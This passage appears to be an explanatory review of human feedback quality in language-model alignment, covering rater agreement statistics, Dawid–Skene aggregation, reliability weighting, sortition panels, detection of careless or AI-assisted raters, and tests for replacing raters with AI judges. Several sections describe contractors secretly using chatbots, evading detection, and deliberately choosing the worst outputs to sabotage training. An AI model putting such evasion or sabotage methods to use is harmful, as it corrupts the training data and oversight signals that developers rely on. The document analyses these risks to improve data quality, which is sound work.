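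*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting in a simulation. Two of its twelve simulated raters were adversarial and gave wrong labels more often than chance. With five labels per item, majority voting was right 87.3% of the time and Dawid–Skene 94.4%. When mediocre raters replaced the adversarial ones, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points. A developer whose raters are all roughly competent will gain less from the method.

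Real raters may do worse than simulated ones because they share misconceptions. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that Dawid–Skene assumes raters' judgments are independent of each other once the true label is fixed. Suppose ten raters judge whether 100 answers are accurate. Half are accurate and half sound confident, but tone is unrelated to accuracy. Seven raters go by tone, and the other three know the facts.

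The majority follows tone every time, so it is right about only 50 answers. Dawid–Skene makes matters worse because it gives no weight to the three raters who know the facts. They match the majority only half the time, so the method treats their ratings as random guesses. The seven who follow tone always match the majority, so the method estimates that they are 100% accurate.

The ratings alone would not reveal the mistake. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves more generally that the same pattern of outputs from a group of AI systems is compatible with either a correct or a wrong consensus. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) encountered this problem when it used Dawid–Skene to estimate an upper limit on how often two AI models agree on a false claim. Some pairs of models exceeded the limit because the method can treat agreement on a false claim as evidence that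 the claim is true.

*JABER* (2026) partly addresses this problem for groups that mix people and AI judges. It considers two explanations for any agreement, that the label is right or that the judges share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgements arrive. A developer can also have specialists check a random sample of answers. In the example above, checking even 20 answers would probably show that the seven raters were close to guessing.

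### Published agreement figures

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped OpenAI train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters who produced the training data had been screened for agreement with the researchers, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not been screened agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not produce a group whose members agreed more with each other.

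OpenAI tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of raters it had not learned from. It divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in their training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the raters shared, though all the raters came from the same small pool.

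Anthropic reported much lower agreement, about 63%, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). But this figure measures agreement between the company's researchers and its raters, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic had selected raters for the quality of their writing and conversation and had not expected them to check many facts. The raters often preferred answers with broken web links.

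When raters choose between two options and pick each half the time, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, and 72.6% to 0.45. Agreement had not risen much by the time OpenAI published *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real work tasks. Experts in the relevant occupations agreed 71% of the time on which piece of work was better, even though they spent more than an hour on each comparison. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

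Some recent datasets have reported kappas close to 0.9, but mainly after disagreement was removed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected three to five ratings of each pair of answers, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It reports the weighted kappa at each stage of processing.

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
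| Raw ratings | 0.489 |
| Keep the three most similar ratings of each pair, and drop pairs where these still differ by more than two points | 0.843 |
| Also drop pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

Keeping only the most similar ratings would raise agreement even if the raters had no opinion. If five raters chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would pick the same answer, so the three most similar ratings would always agree perfectly. With six options the effect is weaker, but agreement still rises. The raters' agreement is therefore 0.489, while 0.878 measures the consistency of the ratings that were kept.

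The same applies to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which reported a weighted kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering. Its raters included specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The paper credits careful recruitment, quality control and filtering, but the figure does not show how much each contributed.

Human review can also change the ratings themselves. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each rating. Zhang and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they left it in and reported weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Developers who publish a coefficient should therefore give the value before any filtering and state how many items they removed.

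### Reward models as a yardstick

When a dataset has only one label per comparison, nobody can calculate how well its raters agreed. For one such dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) instead checked whether eight leading reward models preferred the same answer as the original rater.

None of the eight models agreed with the rater on 7.1% of the comparisons, and only one to three agreed on another 18.7%. Together, these made up more than 25% of the dataset. The share was about 39% for harmlessness comparisons and 21% for helpfulness comparisons. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys, and all eight models disagreed.

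If the eight models had each chosen at random, all of them would have disagreed with the rater on only 0.4% of comparisons. They clearly had something in common, which could have been good judgement or a shared bias. Many reward models learn from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4. Yeh and colleagues chose their eight models from the top of a public ranking called RewardBench, and HelpSteer3-Preference notes that GPT-4 also supplied some of the ranking's "correct" answers. The study may therefore have partly measured how often people disagree with GPT-4.

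The researchers also had three new raters judge 160 of the comparisons, with the option to answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The fewer models had agreed with the original rater, the more often the new raters preferred the response that the original rater had rejected. This supports using the models to find suspicious labels. However, the new raters often judged both responses to a harmful request to be bad. The original rater had to choose one, so a disagreement with the models does not show that the rater was careless.

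Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the dataset by reversing the labels that contradicted all eight reward models' predictions and removing the harmlessness comparisons on which few models agreed with the rater. A language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts. But the judge was GPT-4o, which may favour the same kinds of response as the reward models. They also report that trained models correctly predicted 83% of the labels in the cleaned test data and 72% in the original. Some increase was likely, since the cleaning had removed or reversed labels that are hard for models to predict.

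Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may not match people's true preferences. They suggest using the models only to flag labels that conflict with every model's output, which a rater then rechecks. A person still makes the final decision, and the developer saves money by rechecking only a small part of the data.

### The same comparisons in two formats

Low agreement might come from the format of the task. To test this, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, with two students judging each pair. Each student scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same answers side by side.

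The weighted kappa was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices, so comparing answers did not produce better agreement. Choices derived from a student's scores matched that student's direct choices only 60% of the time. Differences between people cannot explain this mismatch because each student used both formats, whereas Bansal and colleagues' human study used different people for each.

Raters also disagreed about mostly different items in the two formats. Students disagreed strongly about 9.8% of answers when scoring and 13% of pairs when choosing, but these sets overlapped by only 25%, compared with about 11% expected by chance. With two raters per item, one person's mistake can make an item look divisive, which probably explains part of the low overlap. Even so, a developer who drops items disputed in one format may keep many that would be disputed in the other.

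Combining the two formats gave four labels per pair but left alpha almost unchanged (0.45, against 0.44 for choices alone). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that combining them has about the same effect as discarding the ambiguous items. But alpha estimates the agreement between single labels, which does not change when labels of similar quality are added. Combining labels instead makes their average more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two labels would have a reliability of about 0.61 and the average of four about 0.77. The figure for four labels is optimistic because each student supplied two of them.

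### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

If a dataset identifies its raters, a developer can keep all the ratings but give more weight to some of them. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, built such a method on Dawid–Skene. It first estimates each rater's accuracy and the true verdict for each comparison, which can be A, B or a tie. It drops the ties, then trains the language model more strongly on comparisons where the reliable raters agree:

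agreement = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The method calculates agreement from the share of votes for answer A, weighting each vote by the rater's estimated accuracy. If the raters are equally accurate, a five-to-zero vote gives an agreement of 1, while a three-to-two vote gives only 0.03. The method then rescales these values so that an evenly split comparison still has at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

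Huang and colleagues added their method to three common ways of training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They tested it with two small language models, two datasets and three automated scores, for a total of 36 results. The method improved 32 of them and slightly lowered four, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. In a typical case, the win rate on a set of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with a training method called SimPO, which had performed very badly on one of the datasets.

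It is less clear that the method succeeded by identifying the better raters. HelpSteer2 does not record who gave each rating, so the researchers treated all the first ratings as coming from one "rater", all the second ratings from another, and so on. The method still helped, and Huang and colleagues argue that the positions reflect real differences in how people rated. But the method may have helped mainly by removing doubtful comparisons, since it classed about 30% of comparisons in each dataset as ties, compared with about 12% for simple voting.

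On MultiPref, which identifies its raters, the average estimated accuracy was 0.646. Most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had judged very few items, so their scores may not reflect their ability well. A developer should give raters more items to judge before dismissing them because of such estimates. Like Dawid–Skene, the method will also treat a minority of raters with different values as inaccurate. Because AI judges supplied all the test results, those results do not show whether people in that minority would like the trained model less.

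### Choosing the pool of raters

Raters may agree closely within each of two groups even when the groups give different verdicts. When OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT raters, 19 replied, of whom three-quarters were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. At an early stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Collecting more comparisons from such a group gives a more precise estimate of that group's preferences, but does not bring the estimate closer to the public's preferences.

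Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to correct this with sortition, the selection of people by lottery. They started with 1,394 raters from PRISM. Their lottery drew a panel of 145 who approximately matched US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They then compared two uses of the lottery:

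- training only on the panel's comparisons;
- training on everyone's comparisons, but weighting each person by their chance of being drawn.

If the pool has too few older people, for example, each one is more likely to be drawn and so counts for more. In both versions, a person who made hundreds of comparisons has no more influence than someone in the same position who made ten.

The trained models were tested on 3,000 questions generated from 75 principles that a representative sample of Americans had helped to write. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers by how well they fitted the principles. For the largest model, training on the panel's comparisons beat training on the full pool's 61.8% of the time, even though the panel had supplied only about a tenth as many. Reweighting the full pool beat leaving it unweighted only 52.0% of the time.

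The size of that difference is puzzling because the two schemes have the same training objective when averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw. Some of the panel's advantage may therefore come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from training repeatedly on a smaller set of comparisons. When the researchers shortened the panel's training, its lead over another representative group shrank slightly but did not disappear. They drew only one panel for their main experiments, so they could not tell how much the result would vary with a different panel.

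The panel was also meant to represent Americans, but only 56 of its 145 members had taken part from the United States, and 27 were from the United Kingdom. A British and an American rater of the same age, religion and education fill the same quota, but may disagree about free speech or guns. Sana and colleagues accepted this because PRISM had too few American raters to fill all the quotas. Developers who want a representative panel will need to recruit for it from the start, because weighting cannot supply the views of people who never took part.

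## Detecting careless, AI-written and hostile feedback

Ratings can be worthless if panel members click at random, have a chatbot do the work or choose bad answers on purpose, even when the panel matches the population on every quota. Developers and the companies that supply their raters use several checks to detect this behaviour.

### What the usual checks miss

| Check | How it works | What it misses |
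|---|---|---|
| Known-answer questions | The developer mixes in items whose correct answer it already knows | Raters who recognise the test items and take care only over those |
| Attention checks | The task contains a hidden instruction, such as "choose the second answer" | Raters who read carefully but judge badly |
| Completion times | Software flags very fast work | Raters who finish early and wait before submitting |
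| Written reasons | The rater has to explain each choice | Explanations that a chatbot wrote |
| Second reviewers | Another person repeats or inspects the rating | Mistakes that both people make |

Suppose a rater must get at least eight of ten two-choice questions right. Somebody who guesses will pass about 5% of the time. But a conscientious rater who averages 85% on such questions will fail about 18% of the time, so a developer who dismisses people after one bad set will lose many good raters. A longer test separates the two better, but the developer pays for every test question and learns nothing about its model from the answers.

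Passing attention checks doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Everyone included in the results of Keswani and colleagues' kidney study had passed all the checks, and many still contradicted themselves. A second reviewer adds most when they rate the answer before seeing the first reviewer's verdict, because otherwise they may simply accept that verdict.

A rater using a capable chatbot can pass most of these checks at once. The chatbot can answer the known questions, follow the hidden instruction and write a plausible reason, and the rater can wait a few minutes before submitting.

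### Paying raters to match the expected answer

Checks can also change what honest raters report. Suppose 70% of a large pool prefer a warm answer and 30% prefer a curt one, and the developer pays a bonus whenever a rater matches a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who prefers the curt answer earns the bonus 30% of the time if she says so, and 70% if she picks the warm one. If all the raters who prefer the curt answer realise this and pick the warm one, agreement between pairs of raters rises from 58% to 100%, and the minority's view disappears from the data.

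Rewarding matches does less harm when raters are applying a written rule and the answer key is right. But the key may be wrong or incomplete. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, contains several complaints of this kind. A former worker for the rating platform Outlier said that a reviewer without his business expertise had marked down his work, and that managers would rather he raise his average with more good scores than deal with an appeal. A worker at GlobalLogic, a supplier to Google, said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy with guidelines that did not cover many of the responses they saw.

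Pressure to agree can also come from colleagues. In September 2025 the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for the Guardian; the sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted her article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). When two raters disagreed, GlobalLogic held a "consensus meeting". According to one worker, the more domineering of the two "bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli says in the article that such collaboration can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. Some of the agreement measured after a meeting may therefore come from one rater giving way to the other, so a developer should keep the ratings from before it.

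Projects can reward raters for honesty without an answer key. In 2004 the behavioural scientist Dražen Prelec proposed asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. His rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of raters choose the curt reply and the typical prediction was 20%, choosing it earns a bonus even though most people disagree. In theory, honest answers earn the most as long as the group is large and people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. The method adds a question to every item, and it works only if raters believe that honest answers earn more.

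### Contractors who use AI

For his September 2026 report in 404 Media, Cox used internal documents and interviewed three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One described it as "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, in which the employer questioned the "authenticity" of their work.

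One document sets rules for contractors who review other contractors. They may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because the tools "are not reliable", and they may not use AI themselves, even to check grammar or translate. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell a rater why they suspect AI use, since that would make it easier to hide.

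Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that recruits raters. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

It makes sense for reviewers to look at the whole pattern, because honest writers also use dashes and repeat themselves. But the reviewers' error rate is unknown. One contractor said that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, though nobody in the discussion may know the truth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI. If reviewers catch 60 of them but also suspect 5% of the 900 honest raters, they will accuse 105 people, 45 of whom are innocent. A developer could measure how often reviewers catch AI use and how often they accuse honest raters by giving them a mix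 of chatbot output and work that people did under observation.

Keeping the reasons secret also makes it hard for an innocent rater to answer the accusation. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of workers said a company had suspended them, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. One suspended worker was out of work for three months until a manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account for no good reason.

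Some raters find the checks easy to evade. Infrapink, a forum user, posted an article excerpt in which a worker, "Alice", says she tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Another worker, "Bob", used AI for his own tasks at Outlier before becoming a team leader who had to catch others doing the same. He looked for chatbots in random screenshots of workers' desktops, which would miss a chatbot used on a phone. The post doesn't identify the article, so this is weak evidence, but the methods of evasion are plausible.

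None of these accounts shows how common the practice is, since dismissals cover only people whom reviewers caught or wrongly suspected. In 2023, researchers had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. That early figure is now mainly of historical interest, because chatbots have improved enormously and summarising takes much more effort than choosing between two answers, so workers had more to gain from handing it over.

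The harm from raters using AI depends on the task. When raters write example answers, the AI's text goes into the training data, and Cox mentions the risk of "model collapse", in which models deteriorate from training on AI-generated text. When raters only choose between answers, the developer unknowingly pays for an AI's judgement instead of a human's. That judgement may be better than the rater's own, but it can't serve as an independent check on AI judges.

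Raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other, which can make their feedback look better than it is. Their agreement raises kappa and alpha, and the Dawid–Skene model can overestimate their accuracy because their answers match.

### Random and deliberately bad ratings

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for "various AI companies", told Cox they either chose at random or picked the worst output to sabotage the training. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

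Simple arithmetic partly supports that doubt. If 90% of honest raters prefer answer A, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of 2.2 points.

| Pool of raters | Choices for A | Fitted lead |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 90% | 2.2 |
| 5% choose at random | 88% | 2.0 |
| 5% always choose B | 85.5% | 1.8 |

Although saboteurs do more than twice as much damage as random clickers, A still wins easily. But the calculation assumes many people judge each pair. In datasets with one rater per comparison, a saboteur decides the label, and the reward model can correct it only by learning from similar comparisons. Saboteurs also matter more when a few people judge most of the pairs, as they did early in Anthropic's project, or when few raters know a language or subject.

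A rater who always picks the worse answer is fairly easy to find, because she scores far below 50% on known-answer questions. Dawid–Skene can still use her ratings by reversing them, but it can't use random choices because they carry no information. The most dangerous saboteur would rate honestly most of the time and cheat only on a chosen topic, since a good overall score would hide the cheating. A developer with enough test questions on each topic can look for this by calculating each rater's accuracy by topic. The contractor's account comes from one anonymous person and does not show how common sabotage is.

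### What raters say about their working conditions

Some careless ratings may result from the way companies organise the work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the 69% who had to meet an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% found their employer's standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. 15% called their training highly effective.

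The report's summary also states that 87% regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. That figure includes people who said it happened about once a month, which is a generous use of "regularly". Forty-six percent said it happened several times a week or more.

Time limits can encourage the skimming that time checks are meant to catch. A worker at Telus, another supplier, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task effectively earns $7.50 an hour. On some Outlier projects, according to a former worker, a task that ran over its limit expired and the worker was paid nothing for it.

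Google's raters gave the Guardian similar accounts. One said her time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words had been cut from 30 minutes to 15. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she was not an expert. In December 2024 Google told contractors working on its Gemini models to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and instead rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Such notes help only if the developer gives those ratings less weight.

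The rules also changed. Under guidelines from April 2025 seen by the Guardian, a model could repeat a user's hate speech without committing a safety violation, as long as it did not generate any itself. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed. Two careful raters, one using the old guidelines and one using the new, could label the same answer differently, and anyone who pooled their ratings might mistake the disagreement for carelessness.

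Google also said the ratings are one of many "aggregated data points" for measuring its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, bad ratings would mainly mislead Google about how good its models are. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

This testimony is useful evidence about rules and incentives, especially where workers at different suppliers describe the same pressures or a document confirms them. It is much weaker evidence about how many ratings are wrong. The survey's organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted those with grievances. They also didn't check anyone's ratings, and a rater can feel rushed and still be right. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. A supplier could test the effect of time limits or instructions by varying them randomly among raters and comparing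 how many of the same planted errors they catch.

### Openly replacing a rater with AI

If an AI judges a task as well as the raters do, a developer can use it openly and spend less on policing secret use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, proposed a statistical test for deciding when this is justified. It needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items:

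1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, see whether the AI or this rater agrees more closely with the remaining raters. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Test whether the AI does at least as well as the rater, after giving it an allowance because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Accept the AI if it wins against at least half of the raters.

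The recommended allowance is 10 percentage points against crowd workers, 15 against skilled raters and 20 against experts. Suppose the AI agrees more closely with the other raters on 15 of 100 items, the rater does on 20, and they tie on 65. The AI is then at least as good on 80 items and the rater on 85. With the 20-point allowance for experts, the AI wins despite its five-point deficit (p is about 0.007). With the 10-point allowance for crowd workers, it does not (p is about 0.20). The same results can therefore pass or fail depending on the allowance the developer chooses. The allowance is larger against experts because their time costs more, but errors in expert work may also do more harm.

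Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. Of the ten tasks, this is the most like ordinary chatbot feedback. Results also varied within a task. When rating images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on features of colour but struggled with shape. An AI that fails the test may still be as good as the raters, because failing means only that the evidence was not strong enough to justify replacing them.

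The test's standard is agreement with other people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, an AI that always gives the majority's verdict gets a perfect score. The standard version therefore favours the majority even when a minority has noticed something important, as does a bonus for matching colleagues. An AI can also look good because it is compared with poor raters, so Calderon and colleagues advise developers to report who the raters were and how well they agreed with each other.

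The original test suits datasets in which the same people judge every item, which is rare in large rating projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the AI's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many resamples of the items. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The AI passes if the mixed panel's alpha stays above the limit in about 95% of the resamples.

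They tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompting, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95 (47%), though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results varied widely between models, partly because 11 of them were small ones with downloadable weights. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Results also varied by task, with every model passing when judging sentiment in restaurant reviews and none passing on a dataset about persuasion.

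One image dataset came with correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picked out accurate models. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human raters, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Judgements of taste and value are harder to replace. If people barely agree, an AI can pass without learning anything useful. In simulations, even random answers sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs did not reach it. An AI can also pass overall but fail to match a particular group. On a dataset about chatbot safety, four models passed with the full pool of raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

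Neither test can detect errors that the AI shares with the human raters, and both rely on the raters making their own judgements. If two of the three raters secretly used a chatbot, a similar AI could pass by matching the chatbot's verdicts.

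## Asking people about rules instead of single outputs

Somebody who helps write a rule can change every answer the rule covers, while a careless rater who picks the worse of two answers spoils only one comparison. Suppose a developer asks the public whether a chatbot should always recommend a doctor when a user asks about medicines. If one conversation in 200 concerns medicines, a chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day will apply the public's answer 50,000 times a day, to users as different as a nurse checking a dose and a teenager afraid to tell her parents about a prescription.

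### What changes when people judge a rule

A rater who compares two answers can read both, but to judge the medicine rule she has to imagine the conversations it will cover and predict what users will do. Some may see a doctor, while others may stop asking or turn to a worse source. Two raters may both want fewer people to come to harm, yet one may support the rule and the other oppose it because he expects it to backfire.

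Norms also conflict, as Buyl and colleagues' principles did. Someone may agree that a chatbot should both respect users' choices and protect them from harm, but not have decided what it should do when a user wants to stop taking an antidepressant. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives another example, in which warmth conflicts with honesty. OpenAI wants its models to be polite, but not to tell white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests.

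When people disagree about which rules are right, a developer can't test them with planted errors, but can still plant questions about what a rule means. For example, the developer can ask whether "Always recommend a doctor" applies when the user is a nurse. It does, and a person who answers no has misunderstood the rule she is voting on.

Each of the three standards therefore needs a different test when people judge norms.

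| Standard | What it requires of a judgement about a norm | How a developer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Informedness | The person knows which cases the rule covers and what will probably follow from it | Ask what the rule requires in new cases; show evidence of its effects and ask again |
| Consistency | Her support survives rewording, fits her other norms and matches her verdicts on cases | Reword the rule; force a choice between two norms; compare the rule with her rankings of answers |
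| Reliability | Other participants, and other people turning their views into rules, would produce similar norms | Repeat the whole process with a new sample and new editors |

Forced choices matter because people easily approve broad principles. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the problem of non-attitudes extends to models trained on written principles. Someone who agrees that "AI should be fair" may have no view on any case where fairness conflicts with another goal. Even when each participant's answers are consistent, the majority's verdicts on several norms can contradict each other.

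### Inferring rules from rankings

A developer can infer rules from people's verdicts on cases instead of asking about the rules directly. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to requests on which people's values differ. About a third of them lived in the United States. All could read English, and they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests, with four answers to each. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about the best reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

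OpenAI had one of its reasoning models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec, which participants did not read. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

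The 80% figure measures agreement between participants' rankings and the ranker's, so it doesn't show that participants approved of 80% of the Spec. If OpenAI counted the pairs of answers that a person and the ranker put in the same order, random rankings of four answers would match on three of the six pairs on average. The ranker also had to interpret vague passages, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the ranker had already learned about people's tastes. OpenAI could measure this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec.

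OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model drafted new wording for the Spec based on the rankings and people's written reasons. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the new wording, and OpenAI selected the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the judgements and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' reasons supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated version missed. However, this version requires a researcher to read the judgements, which would be impossible with a million participants.

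Even if a new rule fits the rankings better, people may not have wanted it, because many rules can explain the same choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the HelpSteer2 dataset. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what this means, and the rater slightly preferred the longer one. A developer might infer that models should give more detail. But the rater's written explanation was about tone. The shorter answer seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English".

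OpenAI also collected participants' reasons, which narrow down the possible rules. But it says that deciding whether reasons about one conversation support a general rule "is not an exact science", and that being certain would require asking people about the rule itself and its effects. OpenAI did not do this, so participants never saw the final proposals. The automated proposals could also change depending on which model did the ranking, which makes them less reliable however careful the participants were.

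OpenAI also acknowledges that people judged cases in isolation. Someone might approve of an erotic story without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI's staff weighed such risks afterwards in an internal review, asking, for instance, whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and set some aside. Under Coyne's three roles for raters, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority.

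### Criteria for a single request

Participants in the same study also gave feedback that was closer to a norm, by rating criteria for what a good answer should do. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria in *CoVal*. After ranking the four answers to a request, each person rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). People could also write and rate their own, which other participants did not see. When the request was whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, they wanted arguments on both sides and evidence from real trials, and they objected to any hint that poorer people are lazy.

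Language models then removed entries that were irrelevant, unclear, self-contradictory ("be neutral and take a position on one side") or not criteria at all ("+1"), which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. The full dataset keeps them all, including those that conflict. For example, one criterion for a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another calls for relevant Islamic context. A shorter core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that are meant to be compatible. Language models merged and selected these, and humans reviewed them.

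The selection did not always remove conflicts. In one request, a parent wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core criteria require a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would call that affirmation an opinion. In the published scores, two GPT-5 models met both criteria, although their answers included scripts with a blank for the parent to fill in the family's belief.

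To score an answer against the full version, Hitzig and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. The weight of each criterion is

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

If 16 people gave a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If one person wrote a criterion and rated it 10, its weight is also 10, so the formula gives one enthusiast as much influence as 16 people with moderate views. The core score is the share of the criteria that the answer meets.

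### Why the crowd is easier to predict than a person

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people: 685 from the original study and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. For 140 of the requests, they had a language model write two new versions of the answer that the original participants had ranked highest. One incorporated up to three of the criteria, and the other aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. People then ranked all three versions.

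| What the score had to predict | Full version | Core version | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choice between two answers | A little over 60% | A little over 60% | 50% |
| The order of two answers in the crowd's combined ranking | 75% | 76% | 50% |

Both rows come from the same rankings. The results differ because people disagreed with each other, and combining their rankings removes the disagreement. Suppose that 70% of people prefer one answer in every pair and 30% prefer the other. A score that always sided with the majority would match the crowd's order every time, but would match only 70% of individual choices. If the score sides with the majority on 75% of pairs, it matches 70% of people on those pairs and 30% of people on the rest:

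0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

The example shows how 60% and 75% can describe the same performance, although real pairs are not all split 70 to 30. A developer choosing one default for everybody may care more about the crowd's order, but one who wants to know whether the criteria reflect what a particular user wants needs the 60% figure.

The scores matched the crowd's order less often on the four original answers, agreeing on 61% of pairs with the full version and 58% with the core version. This is surprising, since the same people had ranked those answers and supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are too different to compare directly. The later test may have been easier because one of its three answers was a rewrite designed to meet the criteria. That test shows that people tend to like answers that follow the criteria, but the lower figures for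 the original answers suggest that the criteria explain only part of why people preferred one opinion to another.

### Letting the public propose rules

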